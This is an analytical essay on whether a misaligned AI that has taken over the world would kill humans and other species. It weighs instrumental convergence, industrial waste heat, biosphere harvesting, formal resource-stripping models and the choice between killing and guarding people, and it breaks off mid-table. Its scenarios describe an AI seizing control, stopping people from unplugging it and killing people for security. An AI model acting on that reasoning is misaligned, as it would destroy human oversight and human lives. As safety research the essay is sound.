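# Would a misaligned AI wipe out humans and other species, and what use would living things be to it?

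## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with what its makers and other people want. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems could do harm, argue that a misaligned AI strong enough to take over the world would then kill everyone. Others take the danger of a takeover just as seriously but expect many people to survive it. They disagree about whether the AI would have a reason to destroy living things once nobody could stop it, and whether people, cattle, forests or soil bacteria would be of any use to it alive.

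The best-known line on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line closes a passage about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which means machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would survive only if that goal took account of them. Yudkowsky later put the idea in economic terms, in an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016). He said that a machine built to make paperclips doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost is what an agent gives up by not putting land, energy or time to its best other use.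 The economic version is more useful because it lets us weigh the cost of keeping something alive against the benefit, as a farmer does with a dairy cow. The original line considers only the other uses for the atoms.

The AI in Yudkowsky's line is indifferent, meaning that it gives no weight, for or against, to the survival of living things. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case in *But why would the AI kill us?* and summarized it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He said explicitly that this covers only the indifferent case, and that it takes a separate argument to establish whether a real AI would be that indifferent. A misaligned AI might instead care about people a little, or dislike them.

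The question assumes that an AI has already taken over and become a dominant agent, meaning an agent, or a group acting together, that no one else can stop from using the Earth as it likes. The definition includes groups because several AIs with different goals could bargain to divide the planet among themselves and leave humans out of the talks. How likely a takeover is remains a separate dispute. According to a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, the book leaves open three questions that bear on it: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The fate of living things after a takeover depends on what the AI is trying to achieve and what it can do without them.

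### Why a clever machine might want something useless to us, and want a great deal

Saying that an AI has goals does not have to mean that it has feelings. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculates where each move could lead and favours moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In this sense, Deep Blue aims at checkmate without desiring it.

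In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine able to outwit humanity could still aim at something as pointless as paperclips. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could plan brilliantly and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The thesis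 concerns what is possible, and it does not imply that every goal is equally likely or equally easy to build in. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical lesson that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will have any particular final goal, human welfare included. When Yudkowsky asked which of his premises Caplan denied, Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

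*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and its intelligence comes with values. This seems right for animals. Bostrom himself would expect an evolved alien to have motives to do with food, injury and offspring. But this gives people little protection, since the values that come with a wolf's intelligence are the wolf's own and not ours. The objection would have to establish that the values that come with machine intelligence include some regard for humans, which is much harder to show.

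The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that some of an AI's behaviour can be predicted even if its goals could be almost anything. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans in which nobody unplugs it score higher, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting the person who reaches for the plug. More computing power would improve its chess, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so robbing a bank would help too. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he called such tendencies drives, which a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals, meaning things worth having as a means, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so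 many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He suggests that even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. In a footnote, he adds that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

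*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the usefulness of power does not show that an agent would pursue catastrophic amounts of it. Most people pursue money and other forms of power to some degree, but hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. This objection is strongest against the claim that an AI would try to take over at all. A weaker version still applies once an AI controls the Earth, because it might not bother to use the last forest. Bostrom answers that an agent with mature technology and no rivals could expand so easily that even slight gains would justify it, such as more computers to refine its plans or thicker defences around whatever it values. He is writing about expansion into space, though, where the same reasoning can also favour sparing the forest, because an AI that can easily get matter and energy elsewhere loses little by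 leaving the forest alone. Soares replies that an indifferent AI does not have to choose between the asteroids and the forest. It can take both, as long as the living matter yields more energy than the AI uses to get it. That reply works if the AI is truly indifferent, but it is much less secure if the AI has even a weak reason to hold back.

### Four outcomes

One reader of Soares's essay asked in the comments what people mean when they quote a "P(doom)", or probability of doom. It could mean the chance of a misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or just of something bad. People use the term for at least four outcomes, each of which can happen without the others.

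Human extinction is the death of every member of the species. An engineered virus that infected only people could cause it while leaving other species alive. Mass death can fall well short of extinction. An AI fighting for control might kill billions by carrying out threats until governments gave in, then stop because it had gained control. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. An AI could keep everyone fed, housed and healthy while running the planet without consulting any of them. Other species can also die out while humans survive. Suppose an AI kept people in sealed towns on factory-made food and covered the remaining land with solar panels. Humans would survive, along with their gut bacteria and perhaps their dogs, but most other land animals would not.

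By definition, a misaligned AI that dominates the Earth has very nearly brought about disempowerment already. The other three outcomes remain open, and estimates vary greatly depending on which one a person means. In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave what he called extremely rough odds, assuming a misaligned AI has taken over. He put a 50% chance on its killing more than 99% of people and, if it did so, two chances in three on its killing everyone, which makes extinction by killing about one in three. He later lowered the figures to perhaps 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. These are one person's guesses, but someone with a single picture of the future could truthfully give a high or a low number depending on the question. Greenblatt also doesn't count it as killing if the AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan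 but doesn't let human civilisation continue beyond that. Humans would still go extinct in that case if nobody had children in the meantime.

### When an agent keeps a living thing

For humans to stay around, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they would have to remain useful to the AI or the AI would have to care about them. A further possibility is that somebody else pays. Soares grants that an AI might store human minds and sell them to aliens, for instance, strange as that sounds. Put together with the costs, this gives a rule that applies to any species. A dominant agent keeps it if

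use + care + payment > cost of land, energy and delay + risk.

Use is instrumental value, the worth of a thing as a means to some other goal. Care is final value, the thing's worth to the agent for its own sake, which is zero for an indifferent AI and negative for a hostile one. The cost of land and energy is an opportunity cost, and it includes the energy and materials in the creature's own body, which are the atoms in Yudkowsky's remark. Delay is whatever the agent loses by going slowly enough not to ruin the creature's habitat. Risk is the harm the creature might do if left alone. Humans pose a risk that no other species does, since a humanity that has built one powerful AI might build a second to rival it. Getting rid of something also takes effort, which the agent has to subtract from whatever it would save.

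The use entry needs a correction, because a living thing can do valuable work and still not be worth keeping. That depends on whether there is a substitute, meaning anything that gives the agent the same benefit, such as a robot, a cultured cell or a stored genome. Let *b* be the value of the benefit and *s* the value of the resources needed for the least demanding substitute, including those needed to build it. If the living thing disappears, the agent can go without the benefit and lose *b*, or replace it and lose *s*, and it will choose the smaller loss. The use entry is therefore min(*b*, *s*). Soares applies the same idea to cattle: people have not taken cows apart for spare parts largely because they cannot yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow, and if laboratories learn to culture meat cheaply, the number of cows might collapse. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on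 the book's website, extends this to people, who "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". That may well be true at the limit of technology, but it does not show when *s* will fall below the value of the resources needed for a person's upkeep. Until then, a worker who already exists can be worth keeping, even though nobody designing one from scratch would choose a human body.

A farmer deciding whether to keep a draught ox makes the same calculation. If its ploughing and hauling are worth 2,000 a year to him, but he could hire a neighbour's team to do the same work for 1,500, the ox's use counts for 1,500. Keeping it costs him 800 a year for hay and the rent the meadow would otherwise bring in, 100 for the butcher's price spread over the ox's remaining years, and 100 for the risk of a kick or a disease. These costs total 1,000, which is less than 1,500, so he keeps the ox.

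Then he buys a tractor for his larger fields. Giving it the ox's jobs as well adds only 300 a year in fuel and wear, so the ox's use drops to 300, although it pulls as well as before. The ox now costs him 700 a year more than it brings. If his fondness for it is worth 400 a year to him, he is still 300 short. A farm museum that pays him 350 a year to show the ox to visitors would just cover the gap. A wet field where the tractor sinks could also make the ox worth keeping. If hiring the neighbour's team for that field costs 800 a year, and the tractor does the rest of the ox's work for 250, replacing the ox would cost 1,050 a year. That is more than he spends on keeping it, so he would keep it even without the fondness or the museum. A single job that no machine does cheaply can be enough reason to keep the animal, provided the job is worth doing.

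A farmer who needs an ox to work a wet field has a reason to keep that ox alive, but no reason to keep a second. Keeping it also does nothing for the survival of the breed, because an ox is a castrated bull and a breed needs a herd with cows and bulls. An AI could likewise have work for ten thousand people and none for the other eight billion. If it kept alive only the people it had work for, the result would be mass death without extinction.

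## How industrial growth could destroy life as a side effect

A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat kills the frogs in it without considering whether they are worth keeping. An AI that controlled the Earth could end most life in the same way by rapidly expanding its machines, factories and power supply.

Power use is a convenient measure of industrial growth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts (twenty trillion). Six doublings would bring it to 64 times the 2022 level, and ten to about a thousand times. The physical limits below depend on the number of doublings and hardly at all on their speed, although slower growth would give more species time to move or adapt.

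### Land and fuel

Suppose the AI runs on solar panels that deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, which is a good yield for present technology. Meeting the world's current power use would take an area of panels about the size of Spain. If power use doubled five times, the panels would cover 11% of the world's land. After seven doublings they would cover 44%, and after a little more than eight they would cover all of it. Factories, mines and roads would also take up land, so it would run out sooner.

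The first species to die would probably be those that live in a single valley or on a single island, and large animals such as tigers that need a lot of room. Rats, crows and weeds can live almost anywhere and would last much longer. People could starve while most rainforest species were still alive. An AI that chose its sites by cost could start with deserts, then take farmland, which people have already levelled and connected by road, and leave steep rainforest until late. Most sea life would outlast both people and rainforest species, since solar panels on land take nothing from it directly.

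Plants are also fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote, citing the figure from memory, that burning the living things on a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. The same figure appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which cites the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) estimated that an average square metre of land holds about 10 kilograms of living matter, with 10 million joules of usable energy in each kilogram. That makes 100 million joules, compared with at most 10 million from visible sunlight over an eight-hour day.

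A fresh calculation gives much the same answer. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon by more recent estimates, half what Freitas assumed. Nearly all of it is on land, where it averages 3.7 kilograms per square metre. Dry wood is about half carbon and holds 19 million joules per kilogram, so each square metre carries about 140 million joules. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 200 watts per square metre, or 17 million joules a day. Living things on land therefore hold about eight times the energy of a day's sunlight if all the sunlight counts, and fourteen times on Freitas's narrower measure, so Soares's figure of ten is about right.

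All living things together hold about 2.1 × 10²² joules. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, according to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, which is 1.5 × 10²² joules a day. The biosphere therefore holds about as much energy as a day and a half of sunlight, or two days if we leave out the 30% that the Earth reflects. This ratio is much lower than the one for land, mainly because the oceans take in most of the sunlight and hold very little living matter. Freitas himself estimated about 10²³ joules for the biosphere, nearly a week of sunlight, but he started with twice as much carbon and treated wet tissue as if it burned like dry wood.

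An AI could also burn the biosphere only once, which would power industry for about thirty years at today's rate of energy use. If that rate doubled six times, the biosphere would last six months. Freitas's inventory lists 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon in coal, at least eighteen times as much as in all living things, and coal lies in seams that machines can mine. An AI with no regard for living things might burn both, but the forests would add little energy. One commenter on Soares's essay called the speed gained by harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with the speed gained by not having to keep the planet habitable.

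If an AI did burn living things for fuel, trees would go first, because they hold most of the energy, and the animals that live in them would follow. People would starve, because crops are part of the biosphere, but they would not suffocate. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would use up only about half a percent of the oxygen in the air. Burning all eight billion human bodies would run present industry for roughly two days, so an AI would be unlikely to hunt people for the energy in them.

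### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If *x* is the waste heat from industry as a fraction of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the planet settles at

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + *x*)^(1/4).

If industry gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise by about 54 °C, from about 15 °C (288 kelvin). Temperature in kelvin grows with the fourth root of the total heat, so doubling the heat raises it by 19%.

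The calculation of *x* starts with the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives 1,370 watts. The average over the whole globe is a quarter of that, because half the globe is dark and most of the rest receives light at a slant. The Earth absorbs 70% of this sunlight, which is 240 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Balbi and Lingam treat all the energy that industry uses as waste heat, which gives the following figures.

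| Power use (watts) | Doublings from 2022 | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 6 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 9 | 10% | 7 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12 to 13 | 100% | 54 °C |

The warming is slightly lower, at 0.6, 6 and 48 °C, if the calculation starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space. Both calculations leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, so the true warming could well be more than double these figures. The model is crude, but Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed climate simulations of heavily industrial regions in 2100. Their formula gave 0.36 to 1.8 °C of warming from waste heat, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula is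 accurate enough for counting doublings, because a twofold error in the heat shifts the answer by only one doubling.

The warming at six doublings would add to whatever warming greenhouse gases had already caused. Coral reefs would be among the first to die, along with species near mountaintops that have nowhere cooler to climb. At nine doublings, heat and humidity in much of the tropics could kill a person who stayed outdoors, because sweat does not cool the body when the air is hot and saturated. People could still live near the poles or in cooled buildings if the AI left them land and power. At twelve or thirteen doublings, with an average surface temperature near 70 °C, no animal or plant could live in the open, though bacteria from hot springs could. Balbi and Lingam calculate that growth of about 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years,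 and that an industry that doubled every year would do so in about thirteen years.

How much the planet warms also depends on the source of the power. Nuclear reactors, fossil fuels and power beamed down from orbit all add heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise receive. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost none. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that is already arriving, so they warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would cause 30% as much heating as a reactor of the same output, but this assumes that the panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Panels with 20% efficiency would need five times the area, which would remove most or all of the advantage. In any case, an AI that relied on ground-based solar power would run out of land after about eight doublings, before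 the heat became lethal to most species.

Heat also limits how quickly machines could consume the biosphere. Freitas studied a scenario in which microscopic robots, which nobody has built, copy themselves using carbon and energy from living things. He assumed that making a kilogram of them would release 100 million joules, about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood, so the robots might run short of energy before they had used all the carbon. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would take about twenty months to consume the biosphere. If they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling of their numbers would take about twelve days. Freitas found the slower figure reassuring because people would notice the warming and fight back, but that would not help if nobody could stop the AI.

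### Rock and sunlight

As Yudkowsky's remark about atoms suggests, living things could be valuable raw material for some purposes. The human body is about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is only 0.03%, so a forest would be a richer source of carbon for machines made of diamond-like material than the ground beneath it. Animals would be a poor source of silicon and aluminium, since their bodies contain almost none of either, while the crust is 28% silicon and 8% aluminium. Carbon is also abundant in carbonate rocks, which Freitas lists as holding about 10 million billion tonnes, some 18,000 times as much as everything alive, although extracting it takes energy.

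Mining would therefore do more damage by removing the ground than by collecting the organisms. Lifting the top ten metres off every continent would take about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, or four months of today's power use, not counting the work of breaking the rock and moving it away. This would destroy everything that lives on or in the soil, including forests, farms and the people who depended on them. Microbes deeper down are much harder to reach. Freitas reports bacteria in rock as far as three kilometres below the surface. Lifting that much of every continent would take nearly 30,000 years of today's power use, or about 27 years if power use had doubled ten times. Digging would kill these microbes only if an AI wanted the crust itself in bulk.

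Soares also warned that the AI could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output, leaving the Earth to freeze in the dark. By the same fourth-root law, losing 1% of the sunlight would cool the surface by about 0.7 °C, losing 10% by more than 7 °C, and losing half by 46 °C, and spreading ice would add to the cooling in each case. In complete darkness, plankton and crops would fail first, then the animals that eat them. People with stored food and their own source of power could survive for a while. Microbes that live on hydrogen from chemical reactions in deep rock would last longest, since they do not depend on sunlight.

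Energy use would have to double 44 times from today's level before it required a Dyson sphere capturing the Sun's entire output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If the growth happens on Earth, waste heat becomes deadly after nine to thirteen doublings. This supports the commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* who thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was much more important than the Dyson sphere, and more plausible. The sphere matters mainly if the AI moves its industry into space early and never stops expanding.

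### A model of an agent that strips what it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a mathematical model to explain why an AI that did not care about a place would still take resources from it. In the model, the world consists of separate regions, each in some state. An agent can act in every region, and some actions require resources, such as energy, materials or technology, that the agent may gain in one region and spend in another. The agent scores each region only on how that region ends up, and picks the plan with the highest possible total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

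Their main term is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Building a solar panel is an example if the panel eventually returns more energy than it took to make. They proved three results:

- If a cheap lunch is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes something from that region.
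- If the extra resources make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best plan takes something from that region.
- The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

A toy model called the Bit Universe shows how this works. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose humans live in a region that reads 1111, and the agent cares only about another region that reads 0000. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to change the other two, for a score of 2. It therefore burns the entire human region instead, which gives it enough energy to change all four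 of its 0s and score 4.

If the agent values each 1 in the human region at a tenth of a point, sparing the region gives 2.4 points and burning it still gives 4, so this slight preference doesn't change what the agent does. At 0.6 points each, sparing the region gives 4.4, and the agent leaves it alone, but only because the region already consists of 1s. If people preferred the pattern 1010, the agent would burn their 0s or turn them into 1s, since it has no reason to share their preference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that even an agent that cares about the region where humans live may not leave it in a condition that humans would want.

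The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the results will look trivial to anyone who already found the idea obvious. The proofs are useful because they show what the argument needs to assume. The three theorems establish only that the agent takes something, which could be one hill of iron ore. In the Bit Universe it strips the whole region because there is always another 0 to change, so every extra unit of energy is useful. An AI with more limited aims might stop at the hill. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it does not show when a real, limited system would start to behave this way. The model also leaves out waste heat, because its regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. In the real world, an AI could ruin the human region without taking anything from it.

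### Why doesn't it just go to space?

An indifferent AI could harvest both space and the Earth, as Soares pointed out, so abundant matter and sunlight elsewhere would not protect the Earth. Suppose space is worth 1,000 units to the AI, the Earth's surface is worth 1 unit, and stripping it uses 0.2 units. Going to space and ignoring the Earth yields 1,000 units, while going to space and stripping the Earth yields 1,000.8. The extra 0.8 is a small part of the total, but it is still a gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it hard to argue that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded, given how easily humans have drawn a surplus from the planet.

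An AI might leave a forest standing for a time because all its robots have something better to do, such as building a factory on Mercury. The model allows for this, because the "cheap lunch" in its first theorem uses only resources that the best plan leaves idle. But if harvesting yields more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with more robots than before. A shortage of robots is therefore a reason to delay cutting down the forest, and it protects the forest permanently only if the AI always has a better use for them.

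The paper grants, however, that computers may be easier to cool in space and that sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt. An AI might therefore move its industry off the Earth for its own convenience before the ninth doubling, which would spare the planet the worst of the warming. But it would still have to build its first factories and launch sites here, and they could do a great deal of damage before the move. Soares also argued that an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would have reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones permanently out of reach. An AI without that ambition would have less reason to hurry.

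### From useful to taken

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates two claims that people often conflate: that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them, and that it would be rational for the AI to acquire them. The second also depends on the downsides of trying, the chance of failure and what else the AI could be doing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Only the second claim is a basis for predicting what an AI will do. He also rejects the reply that acquiring resources would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about the AI's desires.

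To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. He represents her desires by giving each way the world could go an independent random score. Given any two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves seizing resources. But when she has more options or a series of choices, he finds that she leans towards options with more predictable results, keeping her present desires, and choices that lead to further choices.

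Gallow warns against inferring that the last of these tendencies favours collecting resources because they open up options. For example, if Sia can either stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, the tendency favours roulette. He concludes that such tendencies at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result differs from that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely because their agent cares only about the final state of each region, while his agent, Sia, can care about everything that happens, including her own actions. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer not to take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms. If she wants to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, hoarding resources would only delay her. Such an agent could be indifferent to a forest and still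 leave it standing, because harvesting it isn't part of what she wants to do.

But a concern for how things are done protects living things only if it happens to rule out the actions that kill them. An AI that insists on elegant proofs can still cover a prairie with the computers that produce them. An AI that dislikes interrupting its work can build other machines to do the harvesting, unless it objects to that too. And if the AI weighs this concern against results, instead of firmly refusing to do the harmful thing whatever the gain, a large enough gain will outweigh it, much as in the third theorem.

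The random scores are also open to question. A goal that rates every possible history independently has no pattern, so it can't be described more briefly than by listing all the scores. An AI trained to write software or run factories is unlikely to end up with a goal like that. The online article *instrumental convergence* makes its claim only about most "compactly describable goals", a much narrower class that includes making paperclips and curing cancer. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task. He sets the point aside because he is testing an argument that treats the AI's desires as unknown, and he thinks experiments are the way to find out what future systems will want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but suggests that the claim may not predict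 very much.

The goals of an AI that has already taken over the world are not a random sample either. Unless it gained control by accident, it thought power was worth the effort. This resolves much of Gallow's doubt about whether such an AI would pursue power, but we still don't know how much industry it would build. It might have seized control only to stop anyone from interrupting its calculation of pi, and then have no use for more than three doublings. At that scale, its solar panels would cover less than 3% of the world's land, or its waste heat would warm the planet by about a tenth of a degree, and most species could survive either.

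## Killing humans for security, and whether nature would outlast them

An AI that wanted only three more doublings of industry could leave most species alone and still have a reason to kill people. Unlike other species, people can unplug computers and write software, and having built one AI able to take over the world, they might build another.

An AI is most at risk of being unplugged before a takeover. Like Omohundro's chess robot, almost any AI has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, but it can do so by taking control of the switch. Once it is a dominant agent, nobody else can reach the switch. A rival AI is a more lasting threat to it, because a dominant agent has to stay dominant.

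### Guarding people instead of killing them

Soares gives security as a separate reason for killing people in *But why would the AI kill us?* Humanity alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but the next superintelligence people built could be. The AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people might build, or watch everyone closely enough to catch any attempt, even while they were trying to fool it. Soares thinks killing them would be much easier.

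By confiscating hardware, an AI could probably stop people from building a rival for a long time, but perhaps not for ever. Today's AI needs specialised chips, which come from a small number of factories, and so much electricity that a large computing centre is hard to hide. An AI that controlled the factories and the power grid could leave people with farms, bicycles and books. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that a great deal of intelligence fits into very little hardware, and people might eventually learn to build a rival from parts that the AI had not thought to take away. To be sure of preventing this, the AI would have to keep monitoring them.

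One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that watching people would take few resources. Several superintelligent AI police for each person would not use much energy compared with the person's own metabolism. They would be copies of AIs and robots the new society already used everywhere else, and they could also look after the place where the people lived.

A rough calculation supports this for a powerful AI. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose the guards use ten times as much, or 1,000 watts per person, which is about what one high-end AI chip draws today. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 × 10¹² watts. That is 40% of the power humanity used in 2022, but 0.04% of what industry would use after ten doublings, and one part in fifty trillion of the Sun's output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also commented on the essay, similarly thought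 that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion while using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Soares and these critics could both be right. Soares finds that killing people would take fewer resources than guarding them, while the critics find that guarding them would take only a tiny share of what the AI owns. An AI with no reason to keep people alive would choose whichever option used fewer resources, however small the saving. But if people are even slightly useful to it, or if it cares about them even slightly, that can outweigh a saving of one part in fifty trillion. Trying to kill everyone would also make people fight who might otherwise have accepted defeat, and the AI would have to keep searching for survivors in hiding.

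### Why a weaker AI might have more reason to kill

An AI that had just taken over might control little more than today's industry. Guarding everyone at 1,000 watts each would take 40% of its power, and if it guarded them badly, one successful revolt could destroy it. Christiano suggested that such an AI might find it hard to keep people from being a threat without killing them. He thought the same problem would be negligible for a very powerful AI.

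The weaker AI is also less able to kill people. Another commenter on Soares's essay thought that the first AI to attempt extermination might well fail. The danger from this motive is therefore greatest when an AI is strong enough to kill people but would still need much of its power to guard them. That period could be short, because if industry doubled every year, the share of the AI's power needed for guarding would fall from 40% to less than 1% in six years. In the meantime, the AI could reduce the threat from humans by confiscating computers, which is much easier than killing eight billion people, some of whose work it might still need.

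War could make even a powerful AI less willing to accept delays to spare people. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two AIs each double their robots every thirty days, and one falls a week behind because it builds around cities and farmland instead of through them. The other then has 18% more robots, which could decide a war between near equals. For an AI without a rival, the lost week would hardly matter. People might also die because they lived near one AI's target or worked for its rival.

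Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people are less likely to die in a war between AIs. But a quick victory would also shorten the period in which guarding people takes a lot of resources, which weakens his argument that the AI would kill them for security.

If several AIs competed, they might still combine against humans. One commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which took control of other peoples' land while constantly fighting one another. But colonial powers also armed local allies against their rivals, and an AI that was losing a war might similarly want human help, at least until the war ended.

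### Could an AI kill everyone?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. All this would have to happen despite people's attempts to understand the catastrophe and respond to it.

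For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could kill all humans. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they studied only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They considered three commonly cited threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

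They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread, and the world has too few warheads to contaminate all its usable farmland. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. The team thought that engineered disease or a deliberate and much more extreme heating of the planet could plausibly cause extinction. But a disease would have to reach communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it. Even if it killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would remain, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world.

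Vermeer's team also listed four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. But this list describes an AI that still faces a working civilisation. A dominant agent already controls the physical systems and needs neither human helpers nor secrecy, so it would need only a reason to kill everyone and the ability to manage without human workers.

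Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argued that once people had lost control to an AI, they would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. People in an isolated valley might escape a sudden disaster, but they would be much less safe from an enemy that could spend a century looking for them. Greenblatt first thought a war with AIs was unlikely to kill more than 99% of humanity, but later called that plausible.

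Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for the three means they studied, but they did not study industrial growth, whose waste heat could kill people whether or not the AI intended it.

Present AI systems could not do any of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, an AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also reports that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so these abilities are not entirely hypothetical.

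### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. About half were experts on a particular risk. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

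Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reported these median forecasts for 2100. The last column is the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of extinction.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
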